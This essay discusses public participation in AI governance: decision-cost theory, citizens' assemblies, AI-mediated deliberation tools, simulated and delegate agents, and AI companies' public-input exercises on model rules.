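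People can sometimes identify the right technical questions without any organised process. In 2019 a landlord in Brooklyn told tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers that facial recognition would replace their keys. The tenants objected that such systems were less accurate for women and people of colour, and that the landlord might use the recordings as evidence for evictions. They could raise both objections, one about error rates and the other about power, without knowing how to build the system. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan.

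Independent technical advice seems to matter a good deal. Gilman reports that when environmental programmes gave affected communities their own technical advisers, the public had more confidence in the projects and the decisions were better. Because the adviser works for the participants, they do not have to rely on the deciding body to tell them what its figures leave out. A housing panel with its own statistician would be much more likely to find out that the department's 11 per cent could also be 27.

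## Weighing speed and cost against the harm of leaving people out

A panel that meets several times, with its own statistician, takes longer and costs more than a meeting of managers. Under Dahl's criterion of economy, saving time is a good reason to let somebody else decide, but the criterion doesn't determine how much influence is worth giving up to save a month. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to work this out in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

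### Balancing two costs

Buchanan and Tullock ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act, and they answer from a single member's point of view. She faces *external costs*, the losses she expects from actions by others that she cannot control. She also faces *decision-making costs*, the time and effort she puts into reaching agreement. Both depend on K, the number of people who must agree.

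Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* starts with K = 1, where any member can act for everybody. In a town run this way, any resident could order repairs to her own street and leave the other taxpayers with most of the bill, so the town would spend too much on streets. As K rises, fewer decisions go against any one member, and the external cost, E(K), falls. It reaches zero when everyone must agree, because each member can then block whatever would hurt her. The decision-making cost, D(K), rises slowly at first, since the others can turn to someone else if one member asks for too much. It rises steeply near unanimity, because the group needs every member's consent and each can hold out for a better deal.

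The best K makes the sum of the two costs as small as possible. At that point, requiring one more person's agreement would add as much to the cost of deciding as it takes off the external cost:

E′(K) + D′(K) = 0

Suppose a group has 100 people, with E = 3600/K and D = K. E + D is smallest when −3600/K² + 1 = 0, so the best K is 60. If urgency makes deciding four times as costly, D becomes 4K and the best K falls to 30.

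| People who must agree (K) | External cost | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if deciding costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 | 10 | 370 | 400 |
| 30 | 120 | 30 | 150 | 240 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 300 |
| 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 | 400 |

These formulas are too simple near K = 100, where the external cost should drop to zero and the cost of deciding should rise steeply. Elsewhere they show that the group doesn't need to find the exact optimum. Any K from 50 to 72 gives a total of 122 or less, so a simple majority would do almost as well as 60. Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special in a majority and would use different rules for different decisions, with a higher K where a decision could do someone severe damage. For example, a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners.

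An emergency does not always justify a smaller group. If haste also makes a bad decision four times as harmful, E becomes 14,400/K and the best K goes back to 60. The group should shrink only when the cost of deciding rises by a larger factor than the harm from deciding badly.

Buchanan and Tullock also compare the total with the cost of having no collective decision. If leaving everyone to act alone would cost the member 130, a collective decision is worth having only when K is between 40 and 90. In the urgent version the total is at least 240, so she would prefer no collective decision, whatever the rule, unless the emergency had also raised the cost of everyone acting alone above 240.

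### What the calculation leaves out

K is the number of people who must agree, so consultation does not change it. If the housing department surveyed all 2,000 applicants and then decided alone, K would be the same as if it had asked nobody. Yet the survey might prevent a good deal of harm by revealing gaps in the records. The model therefore can't help deciding bodies choose between a survey and an advisory assembly, which is the choice most of them face.

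A company that decides alone does not fit K = 1 either, because that rule lets *any* member act for the group. Buchanan and Tullock treat rule by one particular person as a separate case. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they grant that dictatorship is the most efficient arrangement judged only by the cost of deciding, but external costs count against it.

Members are also interchangeable in the model. Sixty residents could approve a housing ranking even if none of them had ever needed a shelter. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on in later decisions, which gives everyone a reason to pick a rule that is good for all. They concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting groups, one of which has more power when the rules are made. Residents with secure homes can be fairly confident that they will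 not be applying for emergency housing next winter, and the persuasion company's managers know that they will be the ones earning money from the assistant.

Finally, the calculation requires estimates of both the costs and the harms. The persuasion company can estimate how much a month's delay would cost it in sales, but nobody records the harm to a relative when a user wears her down. A manager who used only the available figures would therefore tend to set K too low.

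### Progress, safety and participation

The Collective Intelligence Project develops new ways to govern powerful technology. Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched it with a white paper on the "transformative technology trilemma". People who argue about such technology tend to assume that they must give up either progress, safety or participation. The white paper describes the failure that results from giving up each one.

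- *Capitalist acceleration* gives up safety. Start-ups compete to build powerful AI or edit genes, and the public takes part only as customers and investors.
- *Authoritarian technocracy* gives up participation. A few trusted companies or states control the technology because everyone else seems too slow or too dangerous to involve. The white paper's examples include China's response to Covid, which ended in protests and an abrupt reversal.
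- *Shared stagnation* gives up progress. People share power and slow the technology down, and society loses investment in things like nuclear power and new medicines.

The Collective Intelligence Project thinks that better institutions can ease the trade-off. It wants cheaper ways to find out what large groups value, and companies whose investors accept a cap on their returns, so that the pressure for profit is less likely to override the public's answers. Its main example of success is from Taiwan, where civic technologists used Pol.is, a website on which people vote on one another's short statements, to find points of broad agreement that became a basis for legislation.

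In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, this is a plan to lower the whole cost-of-deciding curve. If better methods halved that cost in the invented example, the best K would rise from 60 to about 85 and the total cost would fall from 120 to about 85, so more people would have a say and everyone would be better off. But the white paper is a founding manifesto, and by its own account many of the promising mechanisms lack data on how well they work in practice. Better methods also do nothing for the public if a company prefers not to use them.

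### The fear of losing a race

Another objection is that democratic processes would slow AI down, so democratic countries would fall behind countries that don't use them. Ovadya and colleagues call this the "accelerationist critique". They reply that such processes can be slow but need not be, given enough investment in better ones. They add that people who worry about losing the lead say they want to protect democratic values, and that governing AI democratically puts those values into practice. Good rules might even speed up innovation. Ovadya and colleagues also suggest that democratic processes could ease a race, because a developer could use them to signal that it means no harm and to find common ground with its rivals.

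The appeal to values will not persuade anyone who thinks that losing the lead would end those values. The claim about speed is more useful because we can check it against real processes. How much a process delays AI also depends on what the public is deciding. An assembly on persuasion could meet while the company trained its next model, and would delay the release only if it finished late. The objection is much stronger when the public decides whether to train or release a model at all, because that would cause a real delay. But a mistake in such a decision could do the most damage, so the external cost is higher too.

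### How long participation takes

Most figures on how long public participation takes come from government. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, 2020) collected cases in which people chosen by lot deliberated for at least a day. On average, participants met for 3.7 full days over 6.6 weeks. Citizens' juries and panels, the most common type, averaged 4.1 days over five weeks. Preparation often took longer than the meetings. Among processes with a known preparation time, 98 per cent needed at least five weeks before the first meeting, and about half needed twelve or more.

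Full citizens' assemblies are much slower. Česnulaitytė reports that six of them, in Canada and Ireland, averaged 90 members, 18.8 days of meetings, and 47 weeks from the first meeting to the last. A company that releases a new model every few months would replace the one under discussion before such an assembly reported.

DemNext's *Before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, allows at least two months to secure the authority's commitment and design the process, up to two more for the lottery, and at least four full days of deliberation. It estimates that a small local assembly costs about $26,000, which would pay for 520 nights in a shelter at an assumed $50 a night. Members also bear some of the cost, since organisers paid them or covered their expenses in only 57 per cent of the OECD's cases.

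Suppose the housing department needs its ranking by November. Twelve weeks of preparation and five weeks of meetings take about four months, so a jury commissioned at the start of June could report by the end of September. An assembly of the Irish or Canadian kind, with the same preparation, would not report until the following July, after the winter. If the department doesn't consider involving the public until October, even a jury would be too slow. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a checklist that rules out public deliberation on any issue that "requires an immediate response", and under the Levels Decision Tool an emergency is a reason for a lower level. But many emergencies of this kind are foreseeable because they come with winter each year.

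Public authorities do seem to use much of the advice they pay for. In the 55 cases with data on the outcome, about three-quarters of the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. That figure may be too high, since an authority that ignored its citizens' recommendations has little reason to publish a follow-up.

Some consultations take far longer. In the early 2000s, people in the United States began to question how hospitals allocated kidneys for transplant. The ranking took account of time on the waiting list and expected years of life, and critics asked whether it discriminated against the elderly and neglected urgent cases. After repeated rounds of public consultation, patients, doctors and advocates arrived at a new formula with ten variables, which medical practitioners and patient groups praised. The process took 20 years, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve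 Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). Like the housing example, this case involves a formula that ranks people for something scarce. It also shows that a long consultation can harm people who are neither organisers nor participants, because patients whom the old ranking treated unfairly had to live with it until the discussion ended.

### Using AI to mediate

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-tested attempt to speed up deliberation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. Each person spent about five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the machine used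 those predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the group. The members ranked these drafts and criticised the winner, which the machine then revised. Each question took about 15 minutes.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a group member with brief training and the promise of a bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional might have done better. In other groups, members' views moved closer together after they used the machine. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Views did not converge in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. However, they did converge when participants preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation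 in general.

The machine gave minority opinions at least proportionate weight on average. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, in which 200 people representative of the British population discussed nine questions in three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

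Three hours is a tiny fraction of 18.8 days, but the assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, which take up much of a normal assembly's time. The machine writes a statement in seconds where a human mediator needs several minutes, but writing statements was never the slow part of the process. Organisers still have to get the authority's commitment and run a lottery, and members still have to read, think and write. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that misunderstands the housing records can quickly agree on a mistake.

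The machine might save more time with very large groups. In a 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters, so that residents could inspect the statement at every stage. Nobody had tested this. The researchers warn that a statement acceptable to thousands might be bland, and that it is hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes any that nobody expressed. Participants also never talk to one another directly, which may make them franker but gives them less chance to build trust.

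AI facilitation may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An AI company that used AI facilitation to write its rules on persuasion could easily end up with a panel of people who like AI.

### Sending an agent instead

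Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *Habermolt* that mediators of this kind leave participants with as much reading and writing as before. On their public website, an AI agent instead interviews each user, remembers what she said, and joins discussions on her behalf, sometimes without her knowing that they exist. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

The agents tended to sound alike. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745 for similarity to others in the same discussion (1 means identical in meaning), compared with 0.649 for opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, but the agents may well have been expressing the language model's views instead of their users'.

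Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran a much larger test with 746 people, recruited to match the US population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order, each of which divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. On privacy, for example, the choices included personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance.

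| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued her own case in a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Answered an AI agent's questions, after which it argued for her | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answered an AI's questions, after which it wrote the budget by itself | 6.1 |

The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, 82 per cent on a measure of fairness, and only a little over half on the simple rating in the table. People generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

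Even the "direct" discussion included only one human, so the experiment can't show how agents compare with a real citizens' panel. When the researchers asked people which they would prefer, opinion split evenly. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of influence, since a person can be pleased with an agent that changed nothing.

To study influence, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people. An agent pulled the final budget closer to its person's wishes if that person had told it to write at length, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were built on one company's model. In a real process, someone who knew these tricks could get more than an equal say. Four in five of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

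Agents have some advantages over a panel. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that a company or government cannot share with the public. The persuasion company might show them internal test results, for instance. But a person who isn't allowed to see the evidence cannot tell whether her agent argued well. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify people's input and advise against replacing people with them.

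### Simulating people who were never asked

Using language models to simulate the public, without interviewing anyone, would be cheaper still. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, using national surveys in South Korea. They gave a model detailed profiles of 640 invented Koreans and had it answer eight policy questions as each one. Its answers differed from those of real demographic groups by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured a policy more than another, the simulation matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51.

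Jang and colleagues also tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberation in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after the panel had studied the evidence, and 59.2 per cent after three days of discussion. The researchers built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents and ran the exercise on six language models. Initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model, and all six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction. The simulated discussion was less thorough than the real one, which had expert presentations and moderators, but most of the models had already got the level of support wrong before the discussion began.

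In the transcripts, agents gave reasons, answered one another and changed their minds. But they reached similar positions when they could not see what the others had written, so most of the apparent persuasion had little to do with the discussion. Jang and colleagues think such simulations might help find arguments for people to consider, but they could not test this.

Better models may predict opinions more accurately, but the people they simulate would still not have taken part. If the housing department built agents from its own records, the agents would contain no information about applicants missing from those records, and finding out about such people was a main reason for asking the public. Accuracy would not give people equal standing either, just as correctly predicting a woman's vote does not give the forecaster the right to cast it. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, requiring a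 person's agreement protects her because she can refuse, which she cannot do through an agent she has never heard of.

An agent that a real person has briefed is closer to a lawyer or a delegate. An applicant who works nights could talk to one on her phone for ten minutes and have it raise her points at a meeting she can't attend. She would need to be able to read what it said and correct it before the department decided. Habermolt lets users edit everything their agents write, and sends them a weekly email about the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. These features are little help to an applicant who has lost her phone, and a caseworker would still have to go and find her.

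## What AI companies' public input exercises changed

Several AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. The best-known exercises date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies have long since replaced the models involved. The exercises of 2025 and 2026 used better methods. But in all of these exercises, the company or its partners chose the questions and interpreted the answers, and none gave the public the final say.

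### A constitution made from public votes

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with *Constitutional AI*, in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and training favours the answers that fit better. Anthropic's constitution drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project trained an experimental model on principles from the public instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

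A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not balance the sample by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants then used a version of Pol.is, the website from the Taiwanese example, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. After casting 30 votes, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they could not implement through a constitution, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

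To choose among these, software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 83 per cent of all voters support it, but it scores 0.57. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included.

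*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because the larger group cannot outvote the smaller one, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. If one voter in twenty opposes a statement, and these voters (wheelchair users, for example) are spread evenly across both groups, the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily.

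The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Every principle counted equally, although people presumably cared about some more than others, and there was no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

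The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
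| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it (Elo) | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |

Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons, and a gap of 22 means that raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53 per cent of the time. The difference in harmlessness was just large enough to be statistically significant, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it calls the two models equivalent. (The paper's results table labels this score "harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

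The models also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public's model declined more often on matters of political opinion. Both behaviours fit a constitution that favours objectivity. However, Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether a model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a given principle. The lower bias may therefore come from the principles on accessibility and impartiality or from some other difference between the texts.

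According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. They say the exercise was arguably a move from L0, where the company decides alone, to L1, where the public informs the decision. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set out beforehand how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the statements. The same process could have reached L3 if Anthropic had committed to adopting the result.

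### Large forums and small focus groups

Meta began holding Community Forums in 2022. After a pilot on climate misinformation, it held one on bullying in virtual reality, with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. A later forum on chatbots brought together over 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). According to Democracy Technologies, participants attended two online sessions, one on how chatbots should give advice and the other on how they should interact with people. Stanford researchers published the findings in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

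After discussion, most participants thought it was acceptable for chatbots to seem human and to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as people knew about it. The discussion moved opinions by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions, but its effect on Meta is harder to find. Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, wrote that teams had been reviewing the findings because these could help to plan future work, but named no product that had changed. The participants had also asked for little that would cost the company money, and the features they approved of were ones that an AI company would probably want anyway.

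Google DeepMind consulted far fewer people and asked them for much more detail. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans between December 2022 and March 2023. They ran separate groups for women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians, and paid each participant $150. Experts on online abuse listed themes that mattered to each group, and a language model produced hundreds of sample conversations for each theme. The researchers picked a few ambiguous ones, in which a chatbot might, for example, subtly imply that a Latino person was in the country illegally. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, then discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. The researchers turned these discussions into rules, had specialists review them, and compared the rules with three sets written by developers.

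Anthropic's exercise could show how widely Americans agreed with a principle, but it revealed little about their reasons. STELA could uncover why a well-meaning reply offended someone, but with only 44 participants it could not show how common a view was. The two approaches reflect the choice between consulting a sample of the population and consulting the people most affected. STELA also chose harmful speech as its subject in advance, so it did not cover concerns that might have mattered more to a participant, such as losing her job to a chatbot. The project produced a method and a set of rules but did not train a model on them.

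### OpenAI's survey on its model specification

In 2023, OpenAI started a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI to fund experiments in public input. Funding experiments does not change a company's own rules, but in 2025 OpenAI collected views on the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between five and 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects instead of reading the specification. They ranked four possible answers to each request, gave their reasons, and wrote criteria for a good reply. Showing people possible answers avoided a weakness of Anthropic's exercise, in which people had voted on abstract principles without seeing how a model might apply them.

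An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the specification, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of public support than it seems, because some of the agreement may come from the model's earlier training and not from the specification. OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules.

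The largest disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these into proposals. A researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and separately a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to people's. The researcher was slower but noticed things the model missed, such as the importance people would place on recognising an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept and did not check the final ones with the participants.

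One accepted change clarified the rule on political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the wording, which allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, as long as it does not manipulate people by exploiting characteristics particular to them or their demographic group. Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political messages, but OpenAI refused, citing the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also put off a popular proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, saying it needed more research and product work, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports.

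The persuasion case shows a danger of binding results. At L3, OpenAI would have had to allow tailored political messages unless it could show that this was infeasible or outside the remit. It had a good reason to refuse. People had ranked answers to one request at a time, and helping one campaigner write to one voter looks harmless in a way that helping to write ten million such letters does not. But OpenAI had designed the exercise around single requests, and any company that does the same can use this reason to reject results it dislikes. If participants had discussed mass persuasion before ranking anything, OpenAI would have learned whether they still wanted tailored messages.

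Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released more of the data from this study in *CoVal* (January 2026). The release covers 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria, some supplied by OpenAI and others written by participants. In one request, a manager wants to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the legal penalties and challenge the stereotype behind his request.

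Hitzig and colleagues then scored new answers against the criteria and asked 982 people to rank them. People ranked the higher-scoring answer above the other in a little over 60 per cent of individual judgements, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per request, so it tends to reflect the participants' dominant views. The longer version keeps criteria that conflict. OpenAI presents both as tools for diagnosing how a model behaves, and says that the criteria represent the participants' views and not its own. Outsiders can now measure how far a model's behaviour departs from these participants' views, but OpenAI has no duty to close the gap. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI says that it is still investing in such methods.

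### A forum shared by six companies

Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft held a joint forum in November 2025 on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a Deliberative Poll. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance, and some also answered participants' questions.

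People were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess.

Sharing a forum spreads the cost among the six companies, and no company can quietly drop a finding that the other five have seen. But sharing also makes responsibility harder to assign. If none of the six adds an approval step, each can say that the finding was addressed to the industry. The companies welcomed the findings, but Stanford's announcement mentions no commitment to act on them. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

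The table shows the exercises' democracy levels. Ovadya and colleagues assigned the levels for Anthropic and Meta, and the rest follow from their definitions.

| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Who interpreted the answers | What followed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | The same team | One clause used in a released model | L0 to L1 |
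| Meta's forum on chatbots | Meta and its partners | Stanford, then Meta's staff | Staff reviewed the findings | L1 |
| STELA | Google DeepMind, with outside experts | Google DeepMind, with outside reviewers | A set of rules for research | L0 |
| Democratic Inputs grants | OpenAI and the teams it funded | The funded teams | New methods | L0 |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec | OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers, models and reviewers | Some changes accepted, others deferred or refused | L1 |
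| Six-company forum | The companies and Stanford | Stanford, then each company | No announced commitment | L1 at most |

L1 covers a wide range of behaviour. Meta qualifies for reviewing its findings, and OpenAI for accepting some proposals and explaining why it rejected others. The IAP2 spectrum distinguishes the two better, because its "consult" level includes a promise to tell people how their feedback influenced the decision. OpenAI largely did this, while Meta used its announcement to report what people had said but not what difference it had made.

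### What practitioners say about their companies

Companies choose which exercises to publicise, so interviews with staff are a useful check. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed twelve people between September 2022 and January 2023, before most of these exercises took place. Nine worked in commercial AI labs and three were outside experts on participation.

Most of the interviewees thought participation was good for society, and some thought it was good for business. But they mostly described methods they had heard of, not ones they had used. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, usually specialists rather than members of the public. Many interviewees were chosen for their interest in the subject or volunteered because of it, so the labs as a whole were probably doing even less.

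They named several obstacles to participation. It takes time and money, its value is hard to quantify, and one interviewee said that making language models truthful would take priority. Nobody was clearly responsible for it, so it depended on individuals whose work the company did not reward. Several interviewees worried about exploiting the people they invited. Labs also had little reason to publish what they had learned, since rivals could copy it and journalists might criticise it. Staff also found it hard to ask useful questions about a general-purpose model. One recalled a public discussion of AI's benefits and harms that lacked focus and that the company did not find useful.

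One interviewee's company supported participation but expected particular results, and told staff to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is a worse problem than a lack of money, because a larger budget would only pay for more attempts to get the answer the company wanted. Most interviewees thought regulation could help. Two cited US medical device rules, which they said require companies to involve patients, but another warned that companies would look for ways around any such rule.

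A later study, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), looked at AI development more widely. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups. Twenty-six of the organisations gave shifting decision-making power as one reason to involve stakeholders. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

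| Group | Respondents who said their system affects it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By contrast, 58 per cent had involved typical users. Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it. That comparison is weak for the general public, because 4 per cent of 130 is about five people, but the gaps in the table are large. In the housing case, developers following this pattern would test the screen with caseworkers and never meet an applicant.

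The respondents' reasons for involving people explain much of the gap. The most common reason, given by 58 per cent, was to understand stakeholders' needs, and only 11 per cent wanted to give agency to the people affected. Most involvement consisted of trying out prototypes or testing usability, after the system's purpose was settled. None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's objective with the people who would use it or be affected by it. The survey of 80 academic papers found the same thing in research projects.

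Eight of the ten interviewees said what they learned from outsiders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported that management cared only about bad publicity. This person also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", much as Groves and colleagues' interviewee had. The respondents were mostly recruited through a paid survey platform and worked in many industries, so the percentages may not hold for the largest AI developers. Still, two studies with different samples found staff whose managers wanted participation to confirm a decision they had already made.

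### Participation-washing

Mona Sloane and her co-authors divide participation in AI into participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They argue, in Groves and colleagues' summary, that a company may claim to pursue justice by valuing people's varied expertise and putting marginalised communities at the centre of a project, while it exploits the people it claims to help, using them as labour that often goes unrecognised. They call this participation-washing.

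This charge partly applies to the company exercises. OpenAI's participants ranked answers and explained their choices, which resembles contractors' work training models, and the company gained a detailed dataset. Paying participants helps address the complaint about labour, but it doesn't give them influence. Bergman and colleagues paid their participants $75 an hour, but they also warn that participatory methods can take from communities to improve technology that mainly benefits its developer.

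Some of the publicity also claims too much. Stanford's announcement says that the six-company forum put everyday people "at the center of decisions about AI agents", although it describes no decision they made. Huang and colleagues suggest that members of the public had "directed the behavior of a language model". That is true of their experimental model, but a reader could easily think it refers to the model Anthropic sold. Elsewhere, they warn that their method does not give the public input into how a company is run.

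The charge is weaker where a company publishes enough for others to check its work. Anthropic and its partners released the votes and code used to build the constitution, so anyone can recalculate which statements a different cutoff would have included. OpenAI disclosed that it had overruled its participants on political messages, which a company that wanted only the credit would have had good reason to leave out.

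Ovadya and colleagues defend the early exercises more broadly. They accept that the exercises were imperfect, but argue that these help companies build the knowledge and capacity for something more ambitious. This argument has some merit, because a company that has never recruited a representative sample or turned public views into training instructions is not equipped to carry out an assembly's decisions.

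If the defence is right, later exercises should improve, and their methods have. People now judge actual answers instead of abstract principles, and outside groups check the briefing materials. But the public had no more power in the 2025 exercises than in those of 2023. Two years is a short time, and a company might reasonably want several trials before it gives up a veto. Still, calling the trials preparation becomes less convincing the longer they continue without any transfer of power.

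The companies already know most of what they would need to move from L1 to L2. Anthropic had the votes, a scoring formula and a cutoff. It would also have needed to publish, before the vote, the grounds on which it could amend or reject the result, and to adopt the remaining principles by default. OpenAI could have announced at the start that it would not allow political messages tailored to individuals, and let participants challenge that limit. Both steps would take little effort compared with recruiting 1,000 people. They would be hardest for companies where managers send staff back for a different answer, because everyone could see the original one.

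## Citizens' assemblies on AI and the proposal to let them set its pace

Some public bodies have also consulted people chosen by lot about AI. In 2026 Snohomish County, part of the Seattle metropolitan area, held an assembly on how its government should use AI. With about 870,000 people, the county is the largest place in the United States to have held a citizens' assembly, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Civic Genius, a programme of the League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

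### The Snohomish assembly

The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). A Republican, Nate Nehring, and a Democrat, Jared Mead, had pushed for it. Press reports that summer helped make AI the subject. Staff in nearby Everett and Bellingham had used chatbots to draft policy documents and answer residents' emails. A later report found that a Bellingham worker had told a chatbot to steer its answers about a software contract away from one bidder. The city gave the contract to a firm that charged $1 million more.

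Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to give people without a permanent address a chance to be in the draw. Software then picked 40 people who matched the county's population. They received free childcare and $500 for about 40 hours, a sixth of the hourly rate that Google DeepMind paid its focus groups.

Only 32 of the 40 members came on the first day, and 29 helped form the final recommendations, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public* (Barrett and Greene, 2026). The article was written in partnership with a company whose chief executive addressed the assembly. An assembly that loses more than a quarter of its members may no longer be representative of the county, because people with little free time are probably the most likely to drop out.

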